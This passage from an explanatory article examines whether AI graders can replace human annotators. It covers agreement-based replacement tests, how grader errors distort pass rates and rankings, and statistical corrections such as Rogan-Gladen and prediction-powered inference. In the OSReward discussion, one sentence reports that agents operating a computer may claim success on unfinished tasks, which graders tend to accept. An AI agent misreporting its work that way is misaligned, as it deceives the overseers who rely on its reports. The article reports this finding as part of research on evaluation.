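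A swap can also succeed because the replaced person was an outlier. The human raters' alpha was only 0.035 on whether an answer about energy saving reached a clear conclusion, apparently because one of them applied the criterion differently. Removing that person would raise alpha even if the replacement were mediocre. It was generally easier for the models to match the raters on tasks where the raters agreed less.

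The study also ran the alternative annotator test with a margin of 0.15, and at least one configuration passed on 90 criteria. That figure again reflects the best of about 50 configurations per criterion. Of all the combinations tested, 42% passed. A stronger design would use half of the answers to choose one configuration, then test only that one on the other half.

Small samples make an untested swap hard to interpret, especially when one label is rare. Nakamura and colleagues warn that with 100 texts, changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically. Suppose two people label 100 texts, both say "yes" to three, and only one of them says "yes" to another four. Alpha is 0.58. If the other person had also said "yes" to one of those four, alpha would be 0.71. A change of 0.02 after a swap means little without an estimate of this variation.

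### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, turned the swap into a formal test. They call it the Statistical Turing Test because it asks whether a model can join a group of annotators without being distinguishable from them. It works in four steps:

1. Replace all of one annotator's ratings with the model's, and do this for each annotator in turn.
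2. Draw a random sample of items with replacement. Calculate alpha for the all-human panel and for every panel with a replacement, using the same items for all of them.
3. Repeat step 2 several hundred times and average the alphas for the two kinds of panel.
4. Test whether the difference between the averages is smaller than a margin in both directions.

Step 4 uses two one-sided tests to rule out that the model lowers or raises alpha by more than the margin. The model passes only if both tests are significant. To set the margin, the researchers split the people into two groups, take the difference between the groups' alphas and multiply it by a fraction such as 0.5. The idea is that a model should not change alpha by more than a different set of people would.

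The test was tried on GPT-4o mini with 100 items from each of two datasets. In one, people had rated films from 1 to 5. In the other, crowd workers had judged the truth of politicians' statements about COVID-19 on a three-level scale.

| | Films | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| People in the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
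| Alpha, one person replaced by random ratings | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the model's two p-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed the test on films and failed it on fact-checking, even though it barely changed alpha on either. He and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the task's difficulty and note that the model avoided "true" and "false" in favour of the middle category. That may be a real weakness of the model, but it doesn't show up in alpha, which was slightly higher with the model than without.

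An unstable margin is a more likely reason for the failure. Over ten repetitions, the margin for fact-checking had a standard deviation of 0.030, almost as large as the margin. In some repetitions it must have been close to zero, so no model could have passed. The result is therefore inconclusive. The panel was so large that even random ratings lowered alpha by only 0.008, so random ratings might have passed with a steady margin of 0.034.

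The low p-value for films is also less convincing than it looks. The test treats each bootstrap round as a separate observation, so running more rounds can lower the p-value without any new data. The p-values for films did tend to fall as the researchers ran more rounds.

### Why a better grader can fail an equivalence test

The Statistical Turing Test is an equivalence test, so a model can fail it by agreeing with people too well. If three people are each right on 80% of pass/fail items, with independent errors and equally common labels, their alpha is 0.36. A grader that is always right has an alpha of 0.60 with each of them, because it disagrees only when that person is wrong. Replacing one person with this grader raises the panel's alpha to 0.52 (0.36/3 + 0.60 × 2/3), so the grader fails if the margin is 0.05.

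That is the right result for researchers who want to imitate people, for example to study how widely opinions differ. Researchers who want accurate labels need a non-inferiority test instead, such as the alternative annotator test.

### How the AltRA-Test works

*AltRA-Test* (the name stands for "alternative annotator test with resampled annotations") combines the swap with a non-inferiority test. Each item needs at least three human ratings, but they can come from different people for every item, and the researcher doesn't need to know who gave them. The test has these steps:

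1. From a dataset of N items, draw N items at random with replacement.
2. For each drawn item, pick k of its human ratings at random, usually three.
3. Make a copy of these ratings and replace one of them, chosen at random, with the grader's rating.
4. Calculate alpha for the human panels (R_h) and for the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Calculate the change in alpha plus the margin, R_m − R_h + margin.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 several hundred times. The grader passes if the 5% quantile of the results, the value that 5% of them fall below, is greater than zero.

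The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here 1 − R_h is the people's disagreement, and c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept. The recommended value of c is 0.1, or a 10% increase. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha can fall to 0.56 under this test.

The factor k_c / k adjusts for panel size, where k_c is the panel size for which the researcher set c. With the default k_c = 3 and panels of three, the factor is 1. In a panel of ten, one grader affects alpha less, so the margin shrinks to 0.1 × 3/10 × 0.40 = 0.012.

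A grader has to stay within the margin by enough to allow for sampling error. Suppose the margin is 0.04 and the grader lowers alpha from 0.60 to 0.59 on average, so the change plus the margin averages 0.03. If the 5% quantile of that sum is 0.01, the grader passes because the quantile is above zero. With a quarter as many items, the results would spread about twice as widely, the quantile would be roughly −0.01, and the same grader would fail.

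The formula for the swap also shows how much worse a grader can be than the people and still pass. The table gives the accuracy a grader must exceed on pass/fail items when the sample is very large, both labels are equally common and errors are independent. The last two columns repeat the figures for the alternative annotator test from the previous section.

| Accuracy of each person | Human alpha | AltRA-Test, c = 0.1 | Alternative annotator test, margin 0.1 | Alternative annotator test, margin 0.2 |
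|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 72% | 63% | 47% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 54% | 45% | 20% |

At the recommended settings, the newer test is considerably stricter. If people are right 80% of the time, a grader that is right 72% of the time can still pass, but it can no longer pass by guessing at random.

### Simulations with known answers

With real data, researchers usually can't tell whether a grader that passed should have. *AltRA-Test* therefore starts with simulated ratings, whose correct labels are known. Each item has four possible labels and six simulated human ratings. Each simulated rater picks a label at random on a set share of items, between 10% and 50%, and gives the correct label on the rest. A good test should pass graders that are less noisy than the simulated humans and fail noisier ones.

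With 200 items and c = 0.1, 98% of the better graders passed, as did about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 items, 88% of the better graders passed. On tasks with two labels, only 82% of them passed, even with 200 items. A noisier grader passed at most 8% of the time, when it guessed on 50% of items and the people guessed on 40%.

The researchers ran the alternative annotator test and a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test, which doesn't penalise a grader for raising agreement, on the same simulated data. They varied the margin of each test so the comparison wouldn't depend on one favourable setting. At settings where worse graders passed less than 5% of the time, the AltRA-Test passed more of the better graders than the other two tests. Its advantage was largest with few items, probably because it pools all the ratings, while the earlier tests split them by annotator.

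The earlier tests can't run when each person rates only a few items, so the researchers examined only their own test in that case. Its pass rates hardly changed even when no person rated more than one item.

The comparison comes from people with a stake in the result. Three of the six authors, Calderon, Reichart and Dror, also created the alternative annotator test, so they have little reason to make it look bad, and they used its original code. But they also designed the simulations, used them to choose c, and wrote their own implementation of the Statistical Turing Test. A comparison by another group would be stronger evidence.

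### Which models passed in 2026

The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 300 items from each. Not every model can process every kind of material, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 pairs (35%). When only each model's best result from up to five prompting methods was counted, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best prompt using the same items as the test.

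Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open-weight model. The task mattered more than the model. The table shows five tasks, with the mixed panels' alphas under the step-by-step prompt:

| Task | Human alpha | Alpha with one rating swapped | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 11 of 11 |
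| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.50 | 0 of 11 |
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0 of 11 |
| Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0 of 10 |
| Intensity of loneliness in a text | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | 0 of 11 |

These failures had different causes. On loneliness, the people agreed almost perfectly, and every model fell far short of their standard. On hate speech, the best models lowered alpha by only about 0.03, within the margin of 0.047, but 300 items were too few to rule out a loss beyond it. On captions, the best model lowered alpha by only about 0.02, but this exceeded the margin, which the people's high agreement had reduced to 0.013.

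In 49 of the 71 passes, the mixed panel's alpha was higher than the human panel's, meaning the model's rating agreed with the other ratings more closely than another rating from the same pool of people did. In four other pairs, the mixed panel's alpha was at least as high as the human panel's, but the model failed because the estimate was too uncertain.

About 100 items were often enough. Models that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111. This median excludes models that might have passed with more than 300.

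The choice of prompt made only a modest difference. A majority vote over three prompts gave 83 passes, compared with 75 for plain instructions and 71 for instructions with five examples. An automatic method for improving prompts didn't help the open-weight models.

One dataset allowed a check against correct answers. CIFAR-10H contains small photos that people sorted into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck", and the original photo collection supplies the true labels. The average person was right 94% of the time. The researchers tested 45 combinations of model and prompt:

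| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least as accurate as the average person | 8 | 1 |
| Less accurate | 0 | 36 |

The test gave the right verdict for 44 of the 45 combinations, which is encouraging but limited evidence. The combinations came from only ten models, and judging by the published alphas, all eight passes went to the three Gemini models. The other models were so far behind that almost any test would have failed them. Sorting photos also has a clear right answer, unlike most tasks for which researchers need a replacement test.

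On nine datasets, the researchers could also run the older alternative annotator test, with a margin of 0.1. It gave the same result as the AltRA-Test for 68 of 94 pairs, and it passed 42 models while the AltRA-Test passed 44. Their results differed strongly on some tasks. For irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. For summary quality, Qwen3 8B beat all three annotators in the older test, but swapping it in lowered alpha from 0.60 to about 0.51. Without true labels, nobody can say which results were right, so the case for replacement is unsettled when a model passes one test and fails the other.

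### When people barely agree

The margin grows as people agree less, which makes the test too lenient when human agreement is very low. At a human alpha of 0.20, the margin is 0.08. By the formula for the swap, a grader whose alpha with each person is just over 0.08, less than half the human alpha, could pass given enough items. When human alpha is below about 0.13, even a grader that assigned labels at random could pass if it used each label as often as the people did.

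With 200 items, sampling error makes this less likely. In the simulations, a grader with random labels never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. *AltRA-Test* therefore recommends the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

Five of the 20 datasets fall short of that minimum, and the overall pass rates include them. All seven audio models, using their best prompts, passed on the quality of synthetic speech, where the human alpha was 0.05. The paper takes such a pass to mean that replacing the annotators would change little, because the human labels contain hardly any shared signal. That is reasonable, but those passes shouldn't count as evidence that the models can do the task. The same caution applies to the Statistical Turing Test's result on films,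 where the human alpha was 0.199.

### Groups that rate differently

The swapped rating comes from the whole pool, so the test mostly measures agreement with the largest group. In another simulation, the annotators formed two groups with different correct labels. A grader that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed a much smaller group rarely did, even if it was less noisy than the annotators.

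Anyone who wants a grader to reflect each group's view can run the test separately within each group, as long as every group has at least three ratings per item. The researchers tried this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people, who fell into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

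These failures are weak evidence that the models misjudge what Latinx annotators consider safe, because all of them were narrow and a model is more likely to fail at least one test by chance when it takes 13. They are still a good reason to collect more ratings from that group before relying on the models.

Researchers who want to preserve disagreement but have no information about groups can use an equivalence version, in which a grader also fails if it raises alpha by more than the margin. This version needs far more data. In simulations with c = 0.125, a grader exactly as noisy as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. The researchers who ran the simulations had to choose a new c because at 0.1 the equivalence version passed only 3% of the graders that were better than the people.

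### Errors that people and graders share

Like the alternative annotator test, a swap rewards agreement with people even when they are wrong. Baumartz and colleagues make the same point about student answers, where scoring more accurately than the raters would count against the model.

*AltRA-Test* simulated this by choosing one tempting wrong label for each item, which the people picked in about half of their errors. When the graders didn't share this tendency, 91% of the better graders passed, so some failed for being right where the people were wrong. Only 2% of the worse graders passed, compared with 18% in the alternative annotator test at a margin of 0.1.

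When people and graders shared the tendency, all of the better graders passed, and still only 2% of the worse ones did. This suggests that the test ranks graders against people well, but a grader can be better than the people and still repeat their most common mistake. To find such mistakes, a researcher needs a reference from outside the panel, such as the photos' original labels or a later diagnosis that shows who was right.

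## Can a grader that agrees well still lead to wrong conclusions?

A company comparing two chatbots wants to know each one's pass rate and which is better. A grader's agreement with experts on individual answers doesn't reliably show whether it will get either right, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

### How errors distort a pass rate

Suppose an AI grader passes 90% of the answers that experts consider good and 20% of those they consider bad. On a system with half its answers good, the grader agrees with the experts 85% of the time, and kappa is 0.70. But it passes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of the answers. With the same error rates, other systems get these results:

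| Good answers | Answers the grader passes | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | −7 |
| 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | +5 |
| 20% | 34% | +14 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overrates systems below a certain pass rate and underrates those above it. In this example, that rate is two thirds. The grader also shrinks every gap between systems to 70% of its true size, because it passes good answers 70 percentage points more often than bad ones, a difference known as Youden's J. The systems at 90% and 50% are 40 points apart, but the grader puts them 28 points apart. It still ranks the systems correctly as long as its error rates are the same for all of them.

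A grader of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time (a kappa of about 0.74, based on the published table). But it passed only 62.1% of the answers, while the humans passed 72.0%. It was too strict on 10.8% of the answers and too lenient on 0.9%, so the errors hardly cancelled. One cause was that it rejected some factually consistent answers that were not very specific.

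A grader that agrees less well with experts on single answers can still have a more accurate average. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five graders with human experts on 302 answers. Grok 4.3 was the furthest from the experts on single answers, but its errors went both ways, so its average was only 2 percentage points too high. That was closer than three of the other four graders.

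### How a ranking flips

Suppose a second system gives good answers only 45% of the time, but its bad answers sound convincing and the grader passes 40% of them. The grader then passes 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 40% = 62.5% of its answers, compared with 55% for the first system, which gives good answers 50% of the time. The weaker system appears to lead by 7.5 points, and grading more answers would only make this false lead look more certain.

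If the researcher pools equal numbers of answers from both systems, kappa is 0.59, which doesn't reveal the problem. The kappas for the individual systems are 0.70 and 0.48, so it helps to report agreement separately.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how much a grader's errors can distort its results. If a grader agrees with the true labels on 85% of a system's answers, the measured pass rate can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Two systems therefore have to differ by more than 30 points before agreement alone guarantees the right order. The best models often differ by a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

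They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses. Suppose a grader gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and marks other systems by its own answers. Two better systems get all of those questions right and some of the others too, so their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. The grader gives the 85% system a score of 95%, because that system shares its wrong answer on 15% of the questions, and gives the 95% system a score of 85%, because that one shares its wrong answer on only 5%.

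These are worst cases, and real rankings are often close to the human ranking even when agreement is poor. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five graders judged 4,000 comparisons among nine systems, and their median kappa with human votes was only 0.217. Two of the graders still produced rankings with a Kendall's tau of 0.889 against the human ranking, so about two of the 36 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. For another grader, tau was 0.167, or about 15 wrong pairs. In the Brazilian study of legal search by Fernandes and colleagues, some rankings from AI labels were closer to the reference than rankings from a single auditor's labels, even though the auditors' labels made up the reference.

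*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which AI graders reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. It appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large was the grader, and 11.5 points less accurate when Gemma 4 31B was. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The graders could hardly distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 and 0.18), but did better on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Favouritism towards related models can't explain the reversal, since the Gemma grader also scored Gemma 3 below Qwen.

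### Leniency, length and related models

Many graders are too lenient. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests grading of university-level math proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five graders scored merchant risk assessments 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment-industry experts did. But some graders in *QEDBENCH* were harsher than the experts on complex analysis. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also cites research in which AI graders scored essays lower than people did.

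A lenient grader can rank a worse system above a better one if its leniency helps the worse system more. *OSReward* (2026) tested graders of AI agents that operate a computer. Every grader's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success, which accounted for two thirds of all errors. The graders relied far more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots. They would therefore miss more failures from an agent that tends to claim success than from one that admits when it is stuck.

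A grader that shows no length bias on ordinary answers may still reward padding. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 graders, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 at most. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a smaller study, tested answers that the researchers had padded. On a measure where 0 means no preference, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 in favour of the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12).

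Removing a grader's preference for length can also make its judgments worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that people gave higher scores to longer summaries in the SummEval collection, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and score. Correcting the grader for length on that collection made it worse at finding the best summaries. The correction helped only where people didn't share the grader's preference.

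Graders may also favour their own answers, as GPT-5.5 seemed to in the study of medical conversations with missing information. This bias is hard to prove, since a good model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the names reduced this gap by only about 0.09 places, so hiding them does not prevent the bias. The study compared graders only with one another, not with physicians, so it can't show whose ranking was right.

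*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from the graders' scores for the same answers, and found no sign that graders from three model families favoured their own family. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task and the models. A simple precaution is to use graders from families that aren't in the comparison.

AI graders may treat AI-written material differently from human-written material. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), AI graders ranked every search system built on a language model above a group of benchmark systems that human ratings had ranked first. In *BenGER* (2026), a set of German law problems, the grader's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. But its scores for a correct result had a correlation with human scores of 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on AI-written ones. Error rates measured on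 students' answers may therefore be wrong for a chatbot's answers.

### Correcting a pass rate with measured error rates

If a researcher knows how often the grader errs in each direction, simple arithmetic recovers the true pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works as follows:

1. Experts and the grader label the same sample of answers.
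2. From this sample, the researcher calculates how often the grader passes good answers (its sensitivity) and how often it passes bad ones (its false pass rate).
3. The grader labels all the other answers.
4. The researcher calculates

true pass rate = (grader's pass rate − false pass rate) / (sensitivity − false pass rate)

For the system that appeared to be at 55%, this gives (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50. For the one that appeared to be at 83%, it gives 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90.

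The grader's error rates are estimates, so the confidence interval has to be wider than the usual one. Suppose the true pass rate is 50%, but the grader passes 55% of 1,000 answers, and the researcher measured its error rates on 100 good and 100 bad answers. An interval that ignores the grader's errors runs from 52% to 58%, which excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues' approximate formula gives a corrected interval of about 42% to 58%. When they tried the method on human votes between chatbots, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

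The method works only if the grader's error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the rest of the data. If the researcher corrects the convincing system's 62.5% pass rate from the earlier example using the grader's error rates on the first system, the result is (0.625 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60.7%, still far above the true 45%. The convincing system's false lead over the first system also grows from 7.5 to 10.7 points, because the formula divides the gap by 0.70. Using the grader's error rates on the convincing system gives the correct pass rate, (0.625 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 45%.

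The same thing happened with the biology questions. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma 3's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 to 33.0 points with one grader and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or more because J was close to zero for Gemma 3. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason to use separate error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing them is safe.

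### The Singapore study: calibrating on five labelled datasets

Labelling a sample for every new system takes a lot of work, so Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tried to reuse labels from older systems. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of those six sets.

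Most graders recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so their overall accuracy was still high. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have caught it.

The researchers then estimated 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for each system and both error rates for each grader. They chose the values that best fit the 196 pass rates (14 graders on 14 systems) while staying close to what the experts' labels showed. As in the first example, the equation for each pass rate combines the good answers the grader accepts with the bad answers it wrongly accepts.

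| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing labels | 4.8 |
| Invalid if at least four of 14 object | 2.8 |
| Statistical model without expert labels | 15.8 |
| Statistical model with five labelled datasets | 1.2 |

The model's advantage over the four-vote rule is smaller than it looks, because the model's 1.2 is the average of six errors, while the rule's 2.8 is the largest of six. Each of the model's errors also comes from a single test dataset, since the other five were used for calibration. The six systems were very similar, with five of them producing between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback, so guessing the average of the other five each time would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The study does show that expert labels are essential, since the model's error was 15.8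 points without them.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a grader's error rates are the same for every system. That assumption seems to have been roughly true for these systems, but it was badly wrong for the two models on the biology questions.

### Adding the average difference between experts and grader

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the grader's average without requiring separate error rates. The grader scores everything and experts score a small random sample. The researcher then calculates the average difference in that sample, expert score minus grader score, and adds it to the grader's overall average.

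Suppose the convincing system has written 10,000 answers and experts label 200 of them at random:

- The grader passes 62.5% of the 9,800 answers without expert labels.
- In the sample, the experts pass 92 of 200 (46%) and the grader passes 128 (64%). The average difference is 46 − 64 = −18 points.
- The estimate is 62.5 − 18 = 44.5%, close to the true 45%.

The calculation can also start from the experts' 46%. The grader passed 64% of the sample but only 62.5% of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The method therefore lowers the experts' figure by 1.5 points. The method works the same way for scores from 1 to 5.

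A poor grader would make this adjustment mostly noise. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies it by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the grader gets less informative, so the estimate falls back on the experts' labels alone. For the system that is truly at 50%, with 200 random expert labels and a practically unlimited number of AI labels, the methods have roughly this precision:

| Method | 95% confidence interval |
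|---|---|
| Expert labels only | ± 6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ± 7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.3 points |
| PPI++ | ± 4.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does not help here, even though the grader's kappa is 0.70. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven graders on the chatbot votes, where the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the point at which the correction helps, and on an easier benchmark even GPT-4.1-mini passed it.

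Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the unlabelled answers. Suppose the researcher labels answers only from the system whose true pass rate is 90%. The experts pass 90% of the sample and the grader passes 83%, so the correction is +7 points. Adding this to the grader's 55% for the weaker system gives 62%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 55%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction, which still gives 50% if only the share of good answers differs between the systems. But it fails if the grader's error rates differ. Labelling a random sample from each system avoids both problems.

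The sample also has to be random within each system. If experts label only the short answers, or only those on which several graders disagree, they will measure the wrong difference unless the researcher reweights the sample.

Neither method can correct mistakes in the experts' own labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that forcing raters to choose one label can distort their ratings and lead researchers to pick the wrong grader. They note that prediction-powered inference inherits any such distortion because it builds on human ratings.

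### Why a grader saves at most half the labels

With PPI++, the 200 expert labels in the example are worth about 396. In general, when AI labels are plentiful, each expert label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' labels and the grader's. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with randomly sampled pass/fail labels, unless it uses further information about the items.

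They also prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the grader agrees with the true labels no more often than the system gives good answers. In that case, a grader can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. This condition usually holds when testing a new model that is better than the grader.

On the system that is right 90% of the time, the grader from the first example agrees with the experts on 89% of the answers. Out of every 100 answers, it fails 17, of which 8 are bad and 9 are good, so more than half of its failing grades are false alarms. With its labels added, 200 expert labels are only as useful as about 290 would be alone. High agreement doesn't help by itself. If a system is right 95% of the time and a program passes 95% of its answers at random, the program agrees with the experts on about 90% of the answers, but its labels don't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

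In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The models date from 2024, but the limit still applies to better graders if the systems they grade have improved as much.

The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, for example when the grader has a reference answer. With a grader that makes half as many errors as the system being graded, each expert label could be as useful as up to four labels without the grader.

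### When correction makes replacement unnecessary

A researcher who needs only a system's pass rate doesn't have to show that the grader can replace an expert. Experts can label a random sample of the system's answers while the grader labels the rest, and PPI++ combines the two sets of labels to estimate the pass rate with a confidence interval. If the grader is poor, the interval is about as wide as it would be with the expert labels alone, so the researcher loses little beyond the cost of running the grader.

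This is practical for comparing a few systems that differ clearly. In the example, 200 expert labels for each of two systems near 50% give an interval of about ±7 points for the difference between them. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 2,400 labels per system, or fewer if both systems answer the same questions and experts label both answers.

Correcting a grader's overall pass rate doesn't help when each label matters. An examiner who knows the pass rate is 5 percentage points too high still doesn't know which students should have failed, and a moderator still doesn't know which posts to remove. Correction also doesn't help a team that tests a new model every week and has no experts available to label its answers. The team has to rely on the grader's error rates on earlier models, which are most likely to be wrong for a new model that writes convincing answers.
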